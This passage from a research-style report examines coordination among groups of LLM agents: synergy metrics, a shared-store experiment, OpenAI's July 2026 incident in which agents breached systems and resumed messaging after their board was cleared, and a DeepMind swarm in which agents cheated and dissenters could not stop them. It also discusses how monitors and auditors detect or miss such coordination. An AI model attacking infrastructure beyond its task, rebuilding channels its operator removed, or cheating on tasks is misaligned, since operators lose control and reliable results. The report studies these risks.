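The measure in this study is the one mentioned earlier that can detect dependence between agents without reading their messages. It starts from mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The result, in bits, is zero if X and Y are unrelated, and one if knowing X answers a yes-or-no question about Y whose two answers were equally likely. Time-delayed mutual information takes X from one round and Y from a later one, so it measures how much the present reveals about the future. Riedl mainly used a delay of one round.

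In this invented example, two agents guess either low or high, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Agent A's guess | Agent B's guess | Group's total in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Too low |
| Low | High | Too high |
| High | Low | Too high |
| High | High | Too low |

Someone who has only A's history cannot predict whether the next total will be too high, because it is too high half the time whatever A guessed. The same is true of B's history, but someone with both histories can predict correctly every time. Each agent's guesses alone therefore carry zero bits of information about the next total, while the two agents' guesses together carry one bit. That bit is synergy, which is information that the agents provide jointly but not separately.

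If B had always copied A, and the next total had depended on A's guess, either history would have been enough. The shared information would then be redundancy. In general, the information that a pair carries about the future has four parts:

I(A, B; future) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

Riedl calculated synergy for every pair in a group, with the pair's next guesses as the future. A second test asked whether the whole group's error predicts its next error better than the agents do individually:

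S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the difference between the group's total and the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. A positive S is a sign of synergy. But if several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so S can be negative even when there is synergy. A third test measured how much the guesses of three agents together reveal about the group's next error.

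Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance. To correct for this, Riedl shuffled blocks of rounds, recalculated the scores, and subtracted the typical score of the shuffled games.

### What the prompts changed

| Result | Control | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information in three agents' guesses about the next error | None detected | None detected | Clearly above chance |
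| Groups whose agents differed consistently | Fewest | More | Most |

A prompt asking agents to think about the others made their guesses more informative about what the group would do next and their roles more stable. One agent reasoned that if others guessed 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely." But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so an operator who looked only at success rates could change how a group coordinates without noticing.

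The fall in pairwise synergy makes some sense, because groups also need redundancy to work toward the same goal. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. A further analysis suggested that asking agents to think about others improved performance by increasing synergy. That effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and it is hard to reconcile with the 18% in the table.

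The synergy results also depend on how Riedl processed the data. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, one method of removing time trends showed no synergy among agents told to think about others (p = 0.991), while another showed synergy only among those agents (p = 0.025). In the test based on the group's error, about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The effect appeared when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, so an auditor could not use this test to decide whether a particular group was coordinating.

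Riedl used a single game. Every agent told to think about others also had a persona, so the experiment cannot show what that instruction would do alone. Other models behaved differently in some respects. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop going back and forth, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might do.

Instructions may have a much larger effect on whether agents break rules. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports an OpenAI finding that the normal ChatGPT harness and system prompt made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. But the comparison changed the software as well as the instructions. It also doesn't show whether the agents were still inclined to attack, as Krishnan notes.

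### A shared store that looked private

Unlike Riedl's agents, the four agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) did not know that they belonged to a group. They had short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results. The prompt presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents used the same one.

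Two of the four agents needed each other's results, while the other two could solve their tasks alone. In one run, the first of the dependent pair had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. The first agent saved 34 under the name "C_B" and the second saved 39 under "C_A". Each then looked at the list of entries, opened the other agent's entry, and answered 1,326.

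An agent had at most 20 steps, and in each it could list the entries, read one, write one or submit an answer. This table shows the original experiment, without runs that the researchers excluded for technical faults:

| Model | One of the pair saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
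| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. In 493 of the 501 runs in which an agent saw someone else's entry in the list, an agent then read one. These runs include a replication by a second researcher, who rebuilt the system from a written description without seeing the original code or results. The broad pattern was the same in the replication, although technical faults left almost no usable GPT-5.4 runs and GPT-5.4 mini agents read one another's entries less often.

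The researchers then gave each agent a store that really was private, without changing the prompt. The number of runs in which both GPT-6 Astra agents answered correctly fell from 49 of 50 to zero, and from 47 of 50 to zero in the replication. The agents kept saving their results and checking for new ones, but no entries from their partner ever arrived.

### What happened without one sentence

The standard prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". It is ordinary advice for careful work and does not mention other agents. Abrahamsson and colleagues removed it for three models:

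| Model | Experiment | Runs with a read of another's entry, with the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replication | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Original | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Replication | 6 of 29 | 6 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Original | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Replication | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

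Timing explains most of the change in GPT-6 Astra. The agents that needed each other's results all looked at the store in their first step, when it was still empty, and their partner usually wrote something one step later. With the sentence, 99 of 100 agents looked again after that and found the entry, while none did without it. Agents without the sentence also saved their own results in only 28 of 50 runs, instead of all 50.

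The disagreement over GPT-5.4 mini probably comes partly from the software. In the replication, this model often sent several commands in one reply, which the program rejected as invalid. Many of those replies began with a command to save a result, so the program removed agents that were about to give their partners something to read.

A model that rarely shares information may still use what it finds. When Abrahamsson and colleagues placed the missing halves in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents used them successfully in all 50 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 48. They conclude that "a model's reticence is not a safeguard; separation is." Their results support this for small groups with a single store. Separation is harder when agents can use file names or web addresses to pass information.

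The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. They saved results about as often in a private store as in a shared one, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. Of 381 agents that had needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process in their reasoning. An auditor who looked for an intention to coordinate would therefore miss most of these cases, but could find them in a log of which agents wrote and read each entry.

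The tasks made coordination unusually easy because they named the missing value, and agents tended to save it under that name. All four agents in a run also used the same model, so the study does not cover groups that mix models.

### Messaging after the store was replaced

When OpenAI replaced its store in July 2026, it did the opposite of the private-store test, removing the contents but leaving the store shared. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that by July 6 the company had cleared the message board and patched the flaw that agents were exploiting, and believed it had fixed the problem. The tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were sending messages again, first on the smaller board and then on the main one.

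Many agents still had impossible tasks, and so still had reasons to communicate. They could also still create folders and see the names of folders others had made, so removing old messages did little to stop new agents from discovering the same way to communicate. In *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), Baronchelli describes agents as having rebuilt a communication channel after its removal. "Rebuilt" may suggest more continuity than there was, since the main board's founder thought many agents were discovering messaging at the same time.

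When the records stayed in place, later agents could inherit specific habits. More agents joined the main board on July 10 and 11, when METR's data show new batches starting. After July 13, another group found the board and adopted its practice of signing messages. Clearing such records may therefore erase particular conventions and claims, even if agents soon start communicating again.

This is only one case, and nobody ran a comparison in which the old store stayed in place, so it is impossible to tell whether the replacement delayed the messages, reduced them or made no difference. The agents may also have learned the habit of messaging in training, and a new store could not remove it. The responders had not designed the replacement to stop communication.

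In a controlled test, researchers could start new agents in three copies of the environment: one with the old messages, one with an empty shared store, and one where agents cannot see anything others create. Half the agents in each copy would get solvable tasks and half would get impossible ones, so the researchers could separate the effect of the old messages from the effects of the opening and the incentive.

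Closing one store also leaves agents other places to communicate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding sites besides the German wiki where agents had gathered. But finding a second site later does not prove that agents moved there because somebody closed the first.

### Whether corrections and objections reach anyone in time

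A correction can fail because an agent does not believe it, never reads it, or has already acted. Yu and colleagues measured only belief, and their most effective correction persuaded about two thirds of the agents that would otherwise have accepted a false claim. The experiment included no irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder.

Abrahamsson and colleagues' timing data show how easily agents can miss a later message, although the entries in their store were results, not corrections. In runs without the sentence about checking again, 53 GPT-6 Astra agents across both experiments looked at the store before their partner wrote something to it. Of these, 25 had already submitted their answer when the partner wrote. The other 28 were still working, but none looked again.

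The share of mistaken actions that a correction prevents is roughly:

(1 − a) × r × c

A correction prevents a share (1 − a) × r × c of the mistaken actions, where a is the share of agents that have already acted, r is the share of the rest that read the correction in time, and c is the share of readers it persuades. Suppose 40% have acted, half of the others read the correction, and it persuades two thirds of those readers. The correction then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 20%, of the mistaken actions. Persuading every reader would raise that only to 30%, so an operator may gain more by pausing the agents before sending the correction.

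The instruction to check again therefore makes accidental coordination in a shared store more likely, but it would probably also help corrections reach agents that are still working. An operator could get that benefit without relying on the store by putting the correction directly into every agent's context.

Agents are also better at rejecting a stored value when they can check it themselves. In the run described above, the two agents with independent tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and one overwrote the other. The agent whose answer was overwritten found 77 in its place, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own answer of 52. The paired agents could not check the value they needed in this way.

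Agents that object to other members' behavior may also lack the authority to stop it. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. The agents could use a shared knowledge base, direct messages and a public message board, according to the abstract quoted by skybrian on the forum Tildes. Some agents began cheating when the group reached harder conjectures, and the practice spread. Import AI reports that other agents tried to counter it but had no means of stopping the cheaters. They could file complaints, but according to skybrian nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

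No one planted the dissenters, so the case shows that some agents will object to what their group is doing. We can't tell how much their objections helped, because there was no comparable group without dissenters. Objections can work when an agent asks for them first, as with the vetoed email on the OpenAI board.

None of these experiments tested a rule that agents must attach evidence to their claims. The closest intervention, Yu and colleagues' reminder to weigh evidence, barely reduced acceptance. A store that rejected any entry without a link to an observation might do better, because agents could not ignore the rule. But somebody would still have to check that the observation supports the claim. In the deleted-folder example, the planning agent could have satisfied the rule by linking its "confirmed" to the notes file.

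### Designing the environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that developers should work as seriously on the conditions in which agents interact as on the behaviour of individual models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, well-behaved agents may lose out to others that ignore the rules.

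Abrahamsson and colleagues' results are good evidence for the general point about environments, because making the store private completely stopped successful coordination even though the models and prompt stayed the same. But their agents gained nothing by harming one another, so the study doesn't test the kind of competition in the fishing example. The DeepMind case is closer, because some agents broke the rules and the others couldn't enforce them, but it is unclear whether agents that had behaved well started cheating because they saw that it worked.

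*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a more concrete design that governs groups of agents through explicit norms, monitoring during the run, rewards, sanctions and assigned enforcement roles. An enforcer with real powers would have addressed the problem of the DeepMind dissenters, but it would need better information than the group has, or it might enforce a false premise.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) prefers several institutions with different powers to a single authority over all agents. He is mainly concerned with agents that have different owners and make deals with one another. The July incident suggests that a single authority can also fail within one company, since OpenAI controlled the store, the tests and the agents but still let the work continue after its staff had found messages.

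Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form norms and trust, traces the problem to the group's culture. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), he argues that the OpenAI agents behaved as a tribe, not a swarm. In his account, members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, while a tribe has shared norms, ideals that motivate sacrifice, and institutions that preserve its ways. If he is right, operators should pay particular attention to which agents others imitate and which records newcomers inherit.

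The spread of mailboxes and signatures fits this account fairly well, but the evidence for shared ideals is weaker. Morris writes that one agent persuaded others to make a sacrifice by arguing that they had nothing left to lose. According to METR, the agent made this argument to only one other, KAM1196A, which may not have gone through with the experiment.

Morris also describes the behaviour as spontaneous. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* gives a reason to doubt this. It cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who has explained that the company sometimes encourages models to achieve objectives together during training. Developers can therefore also intervene during training, before any group has formed.
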